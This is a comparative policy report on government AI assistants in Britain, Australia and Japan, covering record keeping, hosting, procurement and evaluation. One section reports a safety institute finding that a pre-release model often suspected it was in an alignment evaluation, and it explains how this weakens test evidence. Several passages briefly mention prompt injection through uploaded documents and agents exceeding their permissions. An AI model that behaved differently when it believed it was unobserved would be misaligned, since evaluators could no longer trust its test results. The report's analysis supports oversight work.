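On 10 April, DSIT (2025) refused a request for the prompts of four other ministers. It confirmed that it held the information but classed the request as vexatious under section 14 of the Act, because answering would impose a "grossly oppressive burden". DSIT relied on a 2018 Upper Tribunal decision, *Cabinet Office v Information Commissioner and Ashton*, which held that burden alone can make a request vexatious, even when there is a clear public interest in the information. Under the regulator's guidance, a body has a viable case for such a refusal if the request covers a large volume of material, the body has real concerns that some of it is exempt, and it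 can't easily separate the exempt parts.

It is hard to judge whether the ministers' prompts met those conditions, because parts of DSIT's reply seem to belong to a different case. The reply describes search results "unrelated to the issue of" Kyle's ChatGPT history and suggests narrowing the request to emails with a particular subject line. DSIT's *Emails and messages relating to a media query* (2025) records that DSIT also withheld staff emails about New Scientist's story on the same day. The wording fits the request for those emails much better.

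Requesters met a different obstacle with Redbox, as departments told New Scientist that they did not retain the prompts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025). Jon Baines, a data protection specialist at that law firm, found this surprising. He said that courts have not required public bodies to keep records before archiving, but that keeping them would often be good practice. His comments appeared on 28 April, the same day that DSIT published a record describing 30-day storage that even administrators could not open. The departments apparently held the prompts for a month but had set up no way to read them.

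That design puts privacy ahead of auditing, a choice Singapore also faces with Pair. It seems hard to reconcile with another part of DSIT's record, which describes developers reviewing users' star ratings each month and scrutinising the quality of the responses. Either the team could see some answers, or it was judging them from the ratings alone.

DBT's complete copy, by contrast, can support an investigation or an information request, subject to the Act's exemptions. DBT acknowledges a risk to privacy, because the type, tone and content of someone's prompts over time might identify them. A huge, unsorted log also makes it easier to justify refusing a request under section 14. If a department wants its prompts open to scrutiny, it needs to be able to search them by user, date and subject, and to separate the exempt material without reading everything.

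### Why the government closed Redbox

i.AI announced on 23 October 2025 that it was winding Redbox down, according to i.AI's *Insights*. The government gave its reasons in the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Since Redbox's launch, large technology companies had begun to offer secure assistants inside the software that officials already used, often within existing contracts. i.AI's engineers could therefore work on other things. At its peak Redbox had 5,330 users. Over its lifetime it reached more than 6,000, who sent 1.3 million messages, according to i.AI's *Building better government*, which names Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini as the tools now widely available in their place.

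The argument about duplication is reasonable, since a thin wrapper around GPT-4o offers little that Copilot lacks. The evidence that Copilot works better is weaker. The government cited a trial in which Copilot appeared to save officials two weeks a year, but according to a note to its press release on the trial, that figure came from the 20,000 participants' own estimates. A separate DBT trial of Copilot with 1,000 staff found that most users saved time but found no evidence of higher productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025). Neither result compares Copilot with Redbox. DSIT wrote in April 2025 that its evaluators were studying the two products together, but the closure announcement cites no such comparison.

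The announcement also does not mention the stored conversations. If i.AI kept to its 30-day limit, it deleted the last of them within about a month of the service ending. Any answers officials had pasted into emails or briefing papers would have remained in the departments' ordinary files, without the prompts that produced them.

Other tools in the Humphrey suite closed after Redbox. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that the digital government minister, Ian Murray, listed Redbox among several closed pilots in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The others were Parlex, which searched parliamentary debates, Caddy, a chatbot for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice, and Medguard, a support tool for pharmacists. Murray wrote that more modern and widely available platforms had superseded several of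 them. Parlex had more than 700 active users, and i.AI had rolled it out to the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office only in November 2025. Development continued on Consult and on Extract, which digitises old planning records. The Government Digital Service (GDS) described a wider move towards fewer, larger projects in *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026).

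Murray's letter also paused the government's digital sourcing strategy, which was due in March 2026 and expected to explain when departments should build technology and when they should buy it. The government closed its main in-house assistant before publishing general criteria for that choice.

i.AI still maintains Lex, a search service for British legislation that officials can connect to assistants such as Copilot or Claude Code. This may be a sensible way to divide the work. The government looks after the legal data, which it knows well and which lasts for decades, and companies supply the chat tool. It gives the government control over what the assistant can look up, though not over the model that interprets it.

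### DBT Assist and the cost of keeping a tool

DBT was involved with Redbox early, lending a member of staff to the project at Downing Street (Laing and Coyne, 2024, *Generative AI in government*). With i.AI's help, it then got its own copy running in one month, according to *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026). By the time i.AI retired the Redbox code in December 2025, DBT had changed its version so much that it could carry on alone. It renamed its version DBT Assist because staff kept expecting the central government's product.

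DBT Assist has moved away from general chat. Users pick a tool for a particular job, such as Submissions Checker, which looks for weaknesses in advice to ministers, or InvestLens, which extracts information about companies from internal databases. In early 2026 the team was working on another tool to find precedents for trade negotiations. The suite has outlasted the department, which became part of the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade in July 2026, as Apolitical's *DBT Assist* notes. Staff also use bought products. DBT's *10 things we learned running rapid AI experiments* (2026) describes using Copilot agents, tools on DBT Assist and direct development on Amazon's Bedrock, depending on the task.

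The tool probably survived largely because it is specialised. Microsoft has little reason to build a checker for British ministerial submissions. Government communicators have likewise kept their own tool, Assist, which has their professional guidance built in. More than 200 public organisations have used it, according to Government Communications' *The People Factor*. An expert quoted in Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* attributes Assist's success to having a team with a mix of skills in place before the project began.

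Teams like that are hard to assemble. Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that i.AI spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025, including £3.7 million on salaries, and had 46 employees in June against a promised 70. DSIT blamed recruitment delays. DBT filled gaps with a product manager from the recruitment firm Hays and contractors from 6point6, an Accenture-owned consultancy. The 6point6 contractors made up less than half of its Redbox developers. Contractors let a department start quickly, but they can take their knowledge of the system with them when they leave.

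A rough calculation suggests that Redbox's ability to compete with Copilot on price depended heavily on its number of users. i.AI's salary bill was about £80,000 per employee, or somewhat more if the team was smaller for most of the year. At that rate, a team of eight, the size of Singapore's Pair team, would cost about £640,000 a year before any charges for the models. Copilot licences cost between £4.90 and £18.10 per user per month, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. For 6,000 users, that is about £350,000 to £1.3 million a year, so Redbox at its largest could plausibly have competed on price. For DBT's 200 trial users, even the most expensive licences would have cost about £43,000 a year, roughly half of one engineer's salary.

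A department therefore needs better work or better control to justify a small in-house tool. In *Understanding the evaluation's role in measuring the impact of AI interventions*, Morrall (2025) promised that DBT would weigh the benefits of its tool against the financial and environmental costs and the risks to the department. But the evaluation of the trial (DBT, 2026) came out on 28 September 2026, eighteen months after the trial ended. By then the department had renamed and redesigned the tool. An evaluation published that late may help with the next project, but it comes far too late to guide a change of model.

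### Control over a bought assistant

Departments that replaced Redbox with Copilot gave up some control, though less over logs than one might expect. DBT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot evaluation* took usage data from Microsoft's dashboard, which gave the weekly percentage of licence holders who were active in each application. In DBT's Redbox trial, approved staff could examine the interactions themselves. However, Microsoft sells compliance tools that let customers retain and search Copilot conversations. A department that turned them on would have a better audit trail than i.AI's Redbox provided.

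The loss of control was greater for model changes. i.AI selected the models on Redbox's menu and often released a new version of the tool more than once a week. Users who disliked one model could switch to another. With Copilot, Microsoft decides which models to offer and when to replace them. DBT Assist can stay on one model until the cloud host retires it, and its developers can prepare the next one in the meantime.

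Redbox's users lost very little in the way of safety rules, because i.AI had added few of its own. DBT has more to lose, because its purpose-built tools depend on instructions and search settings that its staff wrote. It would also lose a convenient way to run regression tests, since a script can send documents directly to a model on Bedrock. Copilot is harder to test this way because Microsoft can change the search, the instructions and the model together, and the department may not be able to tell which change made an answer worse.

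### The AI Security Institute and models that suspect a test

Britain has much more capacity to evaluate models than either Redbox team had. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests the most capable models, often before release and sometimes with its US counterpart. Its researchers examine whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, how easily users can get around its safeguards, and whether it is likely to act against its developers' intentions. The Institute depends on companies to give it early access.

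Although the Institute and i.AI belonged to the same department in 2025, DSIT's record for Redbox mentions only i.AI's own testing. The one link to the Institute in DBT's record is a plan to evaluate the department's tool with a framework such as Inspect, the Institute's open-source testing software. Inspect runs a developer's set of tasks through a model, and a scoring rule or a second model grades the answers. DBT could use it to run a regression test on old ministerial submissions before each upgrade, though this would not give DBT the Institute's findings about the model.

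The Institute may brief departments privately, but neither record shows that its advice affected which models staff could use. Part of the problem is that the Institute and a department need answers to different questions. A result about biological weapons won't help DBT decide whether a new model drops caveats from trade advice. Results on hidden instructions in documents would be more useful, since officials upload files from outside the government. Results on whether a model exceeds its permissions when it acts on an official's behalf would also be more useful.

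Tests of a model's intentions have become harder to interpret. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test that gives a model an opportunity to misbehave and checks whether it does. A model that considers this possibility hasn't necessarily concluded that it is being tested, and may behave the same way regardless. But its good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

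A hypothetical example shows how much weaker the evidence becomes. If a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs of a test, the usual statistical estimate puts its true rate of misbehaviour below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If it considered in 960 of those runs that it might be in a test, only 40 remain, and they can rule out only rates above about 7%. Even in those 40, the model may have suspected a test without writing that down where researchers could see it.

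The finding may also apply to Fable, which shares Mythos's underlying model. The finding matters fairly little for ordinary drafting. A model that misses a caveat because it can't follow a complicated paragraph will probably miss it whether or not the task looks like a test. The finding matters more for agents with access to files and email, where the concern is what the model might choose to do when nobody seems to be checking.

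Departments could reduce the problem by testing models on real work, which contains fewer signs of an artificial scenario. DBT's store of past interactions would suit this, provided its privacy rules allow the reuse. Redbox handled 1.3 million messages, but i.AI could not have built a similar collection under its 30-day limit.

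## Australia: GovAI Chat and the rule that models run onshore

Three weeks after i.AI announced the end of Redbox, the Australian government announced GovAI Chat, an assistant for its whole civil service, the Australian Public Service (APS). It lets officials choose among several vendors' models in one interface. The Department of Finance runs it and allows only models that run on machines in Australia.

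### Two trials

The Department of Finance opened an alpha trial of GovAI Chat on 28 April 2026 for up to 5,000 volunteers, according to its *APS AI Plan* (2026), a brief for a parliamentary budget hearing, later released under freedom of information law. A beta trial, planned for up to 20,000 people, began on 27 July with new models, better web search and better handling of long documents. At the end of November, GovAI Chat was still in beta and open only to staff at participating agencies, according to GovAI, Finance's shared AI services programme.

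Finance has limited both trials to "OFFICIAL" information, which covers routine government business. In April, GovAI advertised that the beta would accept material up to "PROTECTED", a security classification for information whose release could damage the national interest. In May, Finance expected to finish the necessary accreditation in the third quarter. *Dept of Finance sounds out market for future expansion* (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026) reported that by July the target was late 2026. On 30 November, users still could not enter PROTECTED material or "OFFICIAL: Sensitive" material, which is one level below it.

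The Department of Finance's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* allows the department's own employees to use Microsoft 365 Copilot on its internal network with much more sensitive material than GovAI Chat accepts. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* reports that, under Finance's staff guidance, the classification of the data determines which tool someone may use, whatever the task.

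| Tool | Who may use it | Most sensitive material allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI Chat | Staff of agencies in the beta | OFFICIAL |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot on Finance's internal network | Finance staff | PROTECTED |
| Public versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Finance staff, under the department's rules | Non-sensitive OFFICIAL |

So far, the government's own assistant handles less sensitive material than a commercial product used by the department that runs the assistant. The limit on how sensitive that material can be is close to the one for public chatbots, though GovAI Chat permits personal information where "necessary and appropriate" and Finance bans personal information from public tools. The onshore rule will matter more if GovAI Chat gets its PROTECTED accreditation.

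### The models and who approves them

Sophie Wright, GovAI's product manager, said users could choose among Claude, ChatGPT and Mistral models during the alpha. Finance has since added Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Nemotron and the Palmyra models from the American company Writer to the wider GovAI service, according to iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more*. It is unclear how many of these are in the chat tool and how many are available only to agencies' developers. Gemma is a family of smaller open-weight models, and Google's flagship, Gemini, is not among the additions.

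Finance does not appear to have published a procedure for approving a model. A vendor's model evidently needs an onshore host, and the host must comply with the government's Hosting Certification Framework. When the team described the project for the OECD's *GovAI Chat* (2026), it was still working out which models met its security and sovereignty aims. A program board decided whether the beta was ready to start, with advice from an independent "digital confidence assessment". It is not clear whether the board also approves each new model.

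Finance adds its own safety configuration to whatever the vendor has trained into the model. Gliddon and Pollock describe constraints specific to each model and standing instructions that follow government policy. Shared instructions could narrow the differences between the models Finance offers. But as with Redbox, an official who gets a refusal from one model can try another, so Finance has to test its rules on every model.

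### The model brokerage service

Agencies that want to build their own applications can use GovAI's model brokerage service, a model gateway. GovAI's *What is the Model Brokerage service?* explains that a senior official first signs an agreement, and GovAI then gives the agency a key and registers the internet addresses of its application. The application sends each request to GovAI, which checks the key and permissions, passes the request to the chosen model and returns the answer. The agency pays for the text it processes and does not need a separate contract with each vendor.

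GovAI advertises "full logging of all API calls", but by default it records only metadata, such as the time, the model and the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes). These records could show when an agency's grants software used Claude, but not whether Claude's summary of a grant application left out a key fact. An agency that needs the text must request extra logging or store the text in its own system, preferably before anyone disputes a decision.

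Safety filters are also the agency's responsibility. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Tools*, part of the government's 2025 plan, promised that GovAI would include "predefined guardrails". But for the brokerage, GovAI expects each agency to set up appropriate content filters and complete its own risk assessment. Singapore's PlatformAI, by contrast, supplies the government's filters along with the models. Australia's approach lets a police agency and a tax agency choose different filters, but a small agency may have nobody who can tell whether its filter works.

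The brokerage can also offer models hosted abroad, although Finance rules them out for GovAI Chat. An agency may request one only after completing a risk assessment and putting controls in place. Finance told iTnews that Australian hosting remains the default and offshore use is an exception, subject to limits on the classification of the data.

Finance has not explained in detail why the two services differ, but there is a reasonable case for the difference. An application usually has one job and a known set of data. If an agency uses one to rewrite its published weather warnings in plain English, sending them to a data centre in Oregon exposes little. In a general chat tool, any of 20,000 people might paste in a draft tender evaluation or a complaint about a colleague. The exception also lets developers use models that no host yet runs in Australia. But an application's data can change.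 If the weather agency later adds emails from the public, its original risk assessment will no longer cover everything the application sends abroad.

### What onshore hosting secures

GovAI Chat runs on Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's AWS, which store its data and run its models in Australian data centres. This keeps the data from being processed abroad, which can happen with services that only store data in Australia.

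Running the models onshore gives foreign governments fewer ways to reach the data. If Finance let a cloud host process prompts in any country with spare capacity, each of those countries could try to demand access to the machines under its own law. Onshore hosting removes foreign claims that depend on where the server is. It also puts the machines within reach of Australian courts and inspectors.

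American legal demands are harder to avoid. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, allows American authorities to require companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they possess or control, even if it is stored abroad. Microsoft and Amazon are both American, and how much they could hand over depends on what they keep and whether they can read it. A model that stores nothing leaves little to demand, but GovAI Chat's conversation history and audit logs have to be stored somewhere. Encrypting this data with keys that only the Australian government holds would reduce the exposure considerably, but it is unclear whether Finance does so.

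Keeping a server in Australia also doesn't prevent people overseas from logging in to it. An engineer abroad with the right permissions could fix a fault on a server in Sydney and might see data while doing so. Agencies need rules on remote access and staff clearances as well as location.

Hosting a model onshore doesn't change its training. A copy of Claude in Australia has the same knowledge, mistakes and tendency to refuse as the same version in Virginia. Vendors' usage rules also apply in Australia. For example, GovAI says that people who use its demonstration apps on Microsoft's cloud must accept Microsoft's acceptable use policy.

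Running a vendor model onshore doesn't let Finance keep it past the host's retirement date. The onshore rule may even shorten the time agencies have with each version. GovAI warns that the newest versions may reach the brokerage late because the brokerage depends on specific agreements for Australian hosting. If a model had an 18-month life from its first launch and reached Australia four months late, agencies would have 14 months to adopt it, test it and move off it. Finance could use the delay to read other people's test results and run its own tests, but staff would meanwhile miss any safety improvements in the new version.

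In late 2026, the brokerage's published list of models still included GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Microsoft had retired one version of GPT-4o in March, and Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5 from its own service on 30 November. Either the list is out of date or agencies are using models that are close to retirement.

GovAI tells users that its choice of onshore models means they are "never locked in to a model and never without a service". The claim about lock-in is mostly fair, since someone who dislikes Claude can switch to a Mistral model from the same screen. But GovAI can't guarantee that users will always have a service, because a vendor can withdraw a model or a government can stop the vendor from supplying it. A US order cut off two Anthropic models worldwide in June 2026. Finance could move users to another company's model, but most of its suppliers are American, and the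 French company Mistral's models would still need somewhere to run if the same problem affected Azure and AWS.

Open-weight models offer better protection against this. Finance could download a copy of Gemma or Nemotron and run it on government-owned machines, without relying on Google or Nvidia to keep a service running. But if Finance only rents access to the models through an American cloud, the cloud provider can still cut it off. A usable backup would need Australian-controlled hardware, staff to run it and tests showing that the smaller model does the work well enough. No such backup appears in Finance's released briefs.

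### Conversations as records

The Department of Finance's *GovAI* (2026), a February brief that the department released after a journalist asked for it, describes GovAI Chat as having "auditable responses" and "APS-controlled data governance" but doesn't define either phrase.

"Auditable" seems to cover several features. The Department of Finance's May brief mentions access controls and audit logging. Wright adds that users can check the references behind web searches, and can export a conversation as a screenshot or PDF to show reviewers or save as an audit record "if needed". References help a reader check facts, and access logs may show who used the service, but to reconstruct how GovAI Chat influenced a decision, an auditor needs the full conversation, any uploaded files and the model version.

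User exports are a weak substitute for a central record because officials choose which conversations to save, and those who ask improper questions have the least reason to save them. A screenshot may also omit earlier messages that explain the answer. Finance may well keep the complete text centrally, but there appears to be no public information on whether it does, who can read the text or how long it is kept.

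"APS-controlled data governance" most plausibly means that the public service, not the model's maker, sets the rules for storage and access. Within the government, Finance manages the platform and its security, while each agency is responsible for its staff's compliance. If a health department official misuses the tool, that department has to investigate but may need Finance's logs, so the two would need an agreement about who can see what.

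Archives law also gives agencies a record-keeping duty that the chat service can't meet by itself. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* warns that AI systems generally lack adequate record-keeping functions. Agencies should decide, based on risk, which answers, prompts and sources they need to keep, move those into a proper records system, and check the Archives' retention rules before they authorise destruction. This depends largely on busy officials recognising which conversations matter. One that shaped advice on a new hospital would probably need to be kept, while a request to shorten an email probably would not.

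Australia's Freedom of Information Act covers documents that agencies hold, subject to exemptions, so a saved conversation could be open to a request. A requester may not know whether to ask Finance, which runs the system, or the agency where the user works. The Privacy Act also gives people a right to request their own personal information, and Finance must respond within 30 days, according to the Department of Finance's *Privacy policy summary*. Both kinds of request are easier to answer if staff can search the logs. If Finance kept conversations for only a few weeks, as i.AI did with Redbox, it would delete many before anyone requested them.

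### The missing test results

No results from the alpha or beta trial appear to be public. GovAI ended the alpha on 30 June, and its trial page still had no findings five months later. There is also no published test set, accuracy score or comparison of the models on Australian government work. Finance has not published how many people work on GovAI Chat. Its AI Delivery and Enablement division has A$28.9 million over four years, but that pays for work across the whole APS AI Plan.

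In the OECD entry, Finance at least lists what it intends to measure: time saved, satisfaction, confidence, returning users and willingness to recommend the tool. It plans to relate the results to different types of public service job. It collects feedback through surveys, focus groups, usability tests and buttons for rating answers, which should help it find confusing features and see which professions benefit.

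These measures give little information about accuracy or safety, however. Satisfied users may not notice that a summary has dropped a caveat. The participants are volunteers, who are probably keener on AI than their colleagues, and GovAI asks them to commit an hour a week to the trial, so a high number of returning users is less impressive. A better test would ask experienced officials to mark the errors in briefs written with and without GovAI Chat, without telling them which were which.

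The security work is further along. GovAI says the brokerage supports PROTECTED data and runs on infrastructure assessed under the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP), in which independent assessors check systems against government security requirements. These assessments cover matters such as encryption and access control, but not whether a model is accurate or favours one side in a policy dispute. Neither the assessment reports nor the "digital confidence assessment" meant to inform the decision to start the beta appears to be public.

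The government planned a central register where agencies could share security, foreign-ownership and impact assessments, but it was still being designed in May 2026. The register would spare agencies from repeating the same paperwork. If Finance added regression tests to it, an agency that found a fault in a new model could also warn every other agency before they upgraded.

### A possible replacement for GovAI Chat

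In July 2026, just before the beta began, Finance requested expressions of interest from companies that could replace GovAI Chat or supply other parts of the programme. Responses were due on 24 July. The request did not commit Finance to any contract or spending. Finance might then approach selected companies about specific pieces of work in a second stage.

Gliddon and Pollock report that a replacement would have to serve about 200,000 users and offer models from several vendors. It would have to store, transmit and process data in Australia and be able to pass an assessment for PROTECTED data. Finance also wanted monitoring, audit controls, several layers of guardrails and a cap on each user's consumption. It separately sought model management platforms, which could take over some of the brokerage's work.

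Cost probably explains some of the interest in alternatives. The February brief puts the foundation phase and trial at A$28.2 million, and the expansion from November 2026 to June 2028 at A$137.9 million. The government held back the larger sum until a business case showed value for money. If all 200,000 people had access for the full 20 months, the expansion would cost about A$34 per person per month. At roughly two Australian dollars to the pound, that is close to the highest Copilot price in the British figures. The comparison is rough, because the Australian funding also pays for other GovAI services and user numbers would grow gradually.

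The request suggests that Finance cares more about the conditions under which the assistant runs than about writing the software itself. Finance asked suppliers to meet requirements drawn up for a government service, whereas Britain replaced Redbox largely with products that officials already had. Finance may still keep its own tool, since asking the market for prices is a sensible way to test a business case.

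Finance could buy the chat software and still run the accounts, choose the models and hold the logs. The contract would need to secure powers Finance now has as the developer, including access to complete conversations and a way to run its tests directly against each model. In its list of features, Finance raised the possibility of software that switches models automatically according to the user's prompt, which would make this harder. Switching could save money by sending simple requests to cheaper models, but two officials who asked similar questions might get answers from different companies' models. Unless the log recorded which model version answered each prompt, Finance could not trace a bad answer to the model that produced it.

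## Japan: Gennai and the test of domestic models against foreign ones

Gennai, also written GENAI, is the Japanese government's AI assistant for civil servants. The Digital Agency, which oversees the government's computer systems, built it and runs it for other ministries. Like Australia's GovAI Chat, it offers several vendors' models through a government interface. Japan has also contracted domestic companies to supply models and is comparing those models with the American ones its officials already use.

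The Digital Agency opened Gennai to its own staff in May 2025. Its report on staff use, *デジタル庁職員による生成AIの利用実績* (2025), found that about 950 of its 1,200 employees used Gennai in the first three months, roughly 70 times each. The agency's *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project for “Government AI GENAI” Targeting 180,000 Employees* (2026) announced a government-wide pilot, which opened to about 100,000 people on 29 May 2026 with a target of 180,000. The pilot runs until March 2027, and full operation follows in the fiscal year starting in April. Ministries will then have to pay for Gennai from their own budgets, which will show how much they value it.

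### Models, data and logs

In May 2026 officials could choose among Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Amazon's Nova Lite, according to the Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026), a set of slides on the rollout. By September the list in another set of the agency's slides, *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026), no longer included Sonnet 4.5. The agency announced a collaboration with OpenAI in October 2025, but neither list includes an OpenAI model.

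Gennai runs on the Government Cloud, a group of commercial clouds that meet the government's technical requirements. *ガバメントクラウドでの生成AI活用とガバナンス* (Yamamoto, 2025) listed AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as its providers and said Japan's SAKURA Cloud was preparing to join. Claude and Nova almost certainly reach Gennai through AWS, since Nova is Amazon's own model and the agency adapted Gennai's web application from AWS code.

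The agency's policy is to process and store data in Japan and to bar model makers by contract from training on what officials enter or receive. It does not appear to have published its terms on abuse monitoring.

Digital Agency staff may enter information up to "Confidentiality Level 2", the middle of three levels, which covers non-public material that isn't secret. Every other ministry sets its own limit, so one ministry may allow a document in Gennai that another prohibits.

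DS-920, the government's guideline on buying and using generative AI (Digital Agency, *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン*, 2026), requires officials who plan a system to arrange for logs of inputs, outputs and access. Whoever operates the system should then check for misuse, bias and leaks of personal data, for example by sampling the logs. The Digital Agency operates Gennai, so it presumably holds the logs for the ministries it hosts. A ministry can also run its own copy of the software on its own responsibility, and would then keep the logs itself.

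It is unclear how long the agency keeps the text of conversations. DS-920's template for ministry rules warns staff that they may have to hand over prompts and answers, and says a chat may become an official document if staff share it within the organisation. An official who used Gennai to decide on a recommendation and never shared the chat might therefore leave no official record of it, even if the text survived in a log.

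### Drafting answers to parliament

Members of the Diet, Japan's parliament, send ministries their questions in advance, and officials often work late to draft the replies. In May 2026 the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, told the upper house that Gennai had drafted the answer he was giving, Digital Today reported. He said that staff produce a draft with Gennai and check the facts, and the minister then reviews and approves the text.

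Gennai's older tool for parliamentary questions searches past answers. The Digital Agency's *AI App to Support Parliamentary Questioning* (2026) explains that officials can ask it a plain question without guessing the keywords that a previous minister used. NTT Docomo Business is developing a newer application to analyse the question, find supporting documents, draft a reply and check it for contradictions. The agency launched a prototype on 30 October, according to its *Government AI GENAI*.

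Under DS-920's template, staff must check accuracy and sources in proportion to the risk and be able to explain any output they use. The template does not require a second person to check the draft or anyone to record what they checked. Matsumoto argued that faster drafting would leave more time for careful review. It might, but officials with more questions due by morning may use that time to start on the next answer instead.

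The contradiction check doesn't replace this review. Suppose a minister correctly told the Diet in 2024 that a subsidy covered 300 towns, and it now covers 240. A draft that repeats the old figure would match the record but be wrong, so an official has to look up the current number.

### How the domestic-model trial works

The trial grew out of concern about dependence on foreign suppliers. About 90% of government agencies were using generative AI by September 2025, and nine in ten of those relied on general-purpose models from Amazon and Anthropic, according to a Digital Agency survey summarised in MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027* (2026).

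The Digital Agency invited Japanese companies to offer models in December 2025 and selected seven models in March 2026. By the end of May it had signed contracts with five companies:

| Company | Model | In the SAKURA Cloud trial |
|---|---|---|
| NTT Data | tsuzumi 2 | Yes |
| Fujitsu | Takane 32B | Yes |
| Preferred Networks | PLaMo 2.0 Prime | Yes |
| SoftBank | Sarashina3 mini | No |
| NEC | cotomi v3 | No |

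The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* sets out the plan for testing the three models on SAKURA, the only Japanese-developed service in the Government Cloud. The agency was to build the test environment by August and compare the models in several rounds from September to November. Staff at the agency and several ministries would use Gennai's chat function, see unlabeled answers from different models in random order, and pick the answer they preferred. The comparison models were those already in Gennai, which means Claude and Nova.

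The judges are therefore ordinary users, which is a strength in some ways. An official who writes ministerial letters every week knows better than an outside tester whether a draft has the right level of politeness. Hiding the models' names also stops people from favouring a famous company or a Japanese one.

By early December the agency had not published any results. eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026) reported in August that the agency had also not published the sample size, the mix of tasks, or how it would measure errors and costs, which readers will need to interpret the results. Nova Lite is a light, inexpensive model, so a domestic model could beat it comfortably and still lose to Claude Sonnet. A single average score against "foreign models" would hide that difference.

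The cloud may also affect the result. If SAKURA returns answers more slowly than AWS, users may rate a good model lower or guess which model they are using. eWeek suggests that the agency report model and infrastructure performance separately.

The agency planned to begin its next purchase in November, the same month as the trial's last round of comparisons, with a call for domestic models to use in fiscal 2027. The trial came too late to have much influence on the terms of the call, but it could still inform the choice of winners because the agency promised evaluation tests before selection.

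### Usefulness, language quality and safety

Blind comparisons mainly measure usefulness and language quality, and they are poor at detecting rare but serious errors. Suppose two models are otherwise equally popular, but one invents a legal provision in 1% of its answers, and officials notice and reject half of those answers. The faulty model's share of wins falls only from 50% to 49.75%. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about plus or minus three percentage points, so the trial would almost certainly miss the problem.

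Model comparisons based on users' preferences can favor unsafe answers. An official who asks for help with a grant decision may prefer a confident reply to one that warns that the rules are ambiguous. Comparisons on ordinary requests also rarely show what happens when someone hides malicious instructions in an uploaded document or asks the model for personal data it should not reveal. Testing for those risks requires deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

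The agency's wider plans do include safety. In its September slides, the agency lists accuracy, safety, legal knowledge and a low rate of invented facts among its criteria for choosing models, and commits to running evaluation tests itself. Under a government plan quoted in the slides, officials are also to check domestic and foreign models for bias towards particular values during fiscal 2026, then develop standard methods for choosing between them. These tests could fill most of the gaps in the blind trial. But the agency does not appear to have published the questions or pass marks, so outsiders can't yet tell how demanding the safety tests are.

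The programme also has an industrial purpose, which could conflict with strict testing. The agency wants government orders to create steady demand for Japanese models, and feedback from officials to improve them. It says it will select models on performance, regardless of nationality. If the domestic models perform much worse than foreign ones, it will have to decide whether national independence justifies giving officials a weaker tool.

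PLaMo Translate, a domestic model from Preferred Networks, has translated between Japanese and English in Gennai since December 2025, and the agency says the text stays within the Government Cloud. A specialised job like this may suit a smaller domestic model better than competing with Claude on every task, and the agency can test the model with a few hundred sentences that professional translators have already checked.

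### The verification environment and the open-source code

In the May slides, the work on the government's "AI verification environment" looks more like ordinary software development than laboratory testing of models. Under a contract that runs from May 2026 to March 2027, NTT Data is to develop Gennai's web application, strengthen the underlying system and build tools for managing many ministries as separate customers. Its testing includes unit tests, which check individual pieces of software, and integration tests, which check that the pieces work together. The agency had earlier called Gennai itself a verification environment.

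This work should make Gennai more reliable, but such software tests can pass even when the model gives bad advice. NTT Data also supplies tsuzumi 2, so it is building part of the system in which its own model competes. The agency has decided to run the model evaluations itself, which limits this conflict of interest, but it would still be sensible to keep NTT Data's staff away from the scores and the choice of test questions.

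The Digital Agency released part of Gennai's code on 24 April 2026, under a licence that allows commercial use. Local governments can use the code to build a similar assistant, and outside engineers can check it for security holes. The code doesn't show how the government has configured its live service.

The agency plans a second release for about February 2027, which is to include software for running models on SAKURA, a dashboard for monitoring use and clearer rules for storing logs. It will still exclude the models, the government's shared datasets and its actual logs. The agency does not guarantee permanent maintenance and may eventually stop publishing the code. A ministry with its own developers could then continue the work itself, as DBT did with Redbox.

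### What DS-920 requires

The government adopted DS-920 in May 2025 and revised it on 12 June 2026. Some parts of the revision took effect early, and all of it has applied since 1 September. Ministries must follow it, except for systems that handle state secrets or sensitive information about security and public order. It binds officials and applies to vendors only through procurement and contracts. The draft US contract clause on language models, by contrast, would address vendors directly.

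Each ministry appoints a Chief AI Officer, normally its head of digital affairs or a deputy. The officer sets the ministry's rules, keeps track of its AI systems, handles serious incidents and reports to a central advisory board about once a quarter. The officer is responsible for both promoting AI and controlling its risks. Giving both jobs to one person avoids confusion, but the officer may be reluctant to halt a tool that the prime minister has told ministries to use.

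The Chief AI Officer and the project's planners identify high-risk projects by considering whether an error could do serious harm, who will use the system, and whether staff judge the output before anyone relies on it. One of DS-920's examples is a tool that answers emails automatically. It counts as high-risk, even if the subject is harmless and all the users are officials, because nobody reads the replies before they are sent.

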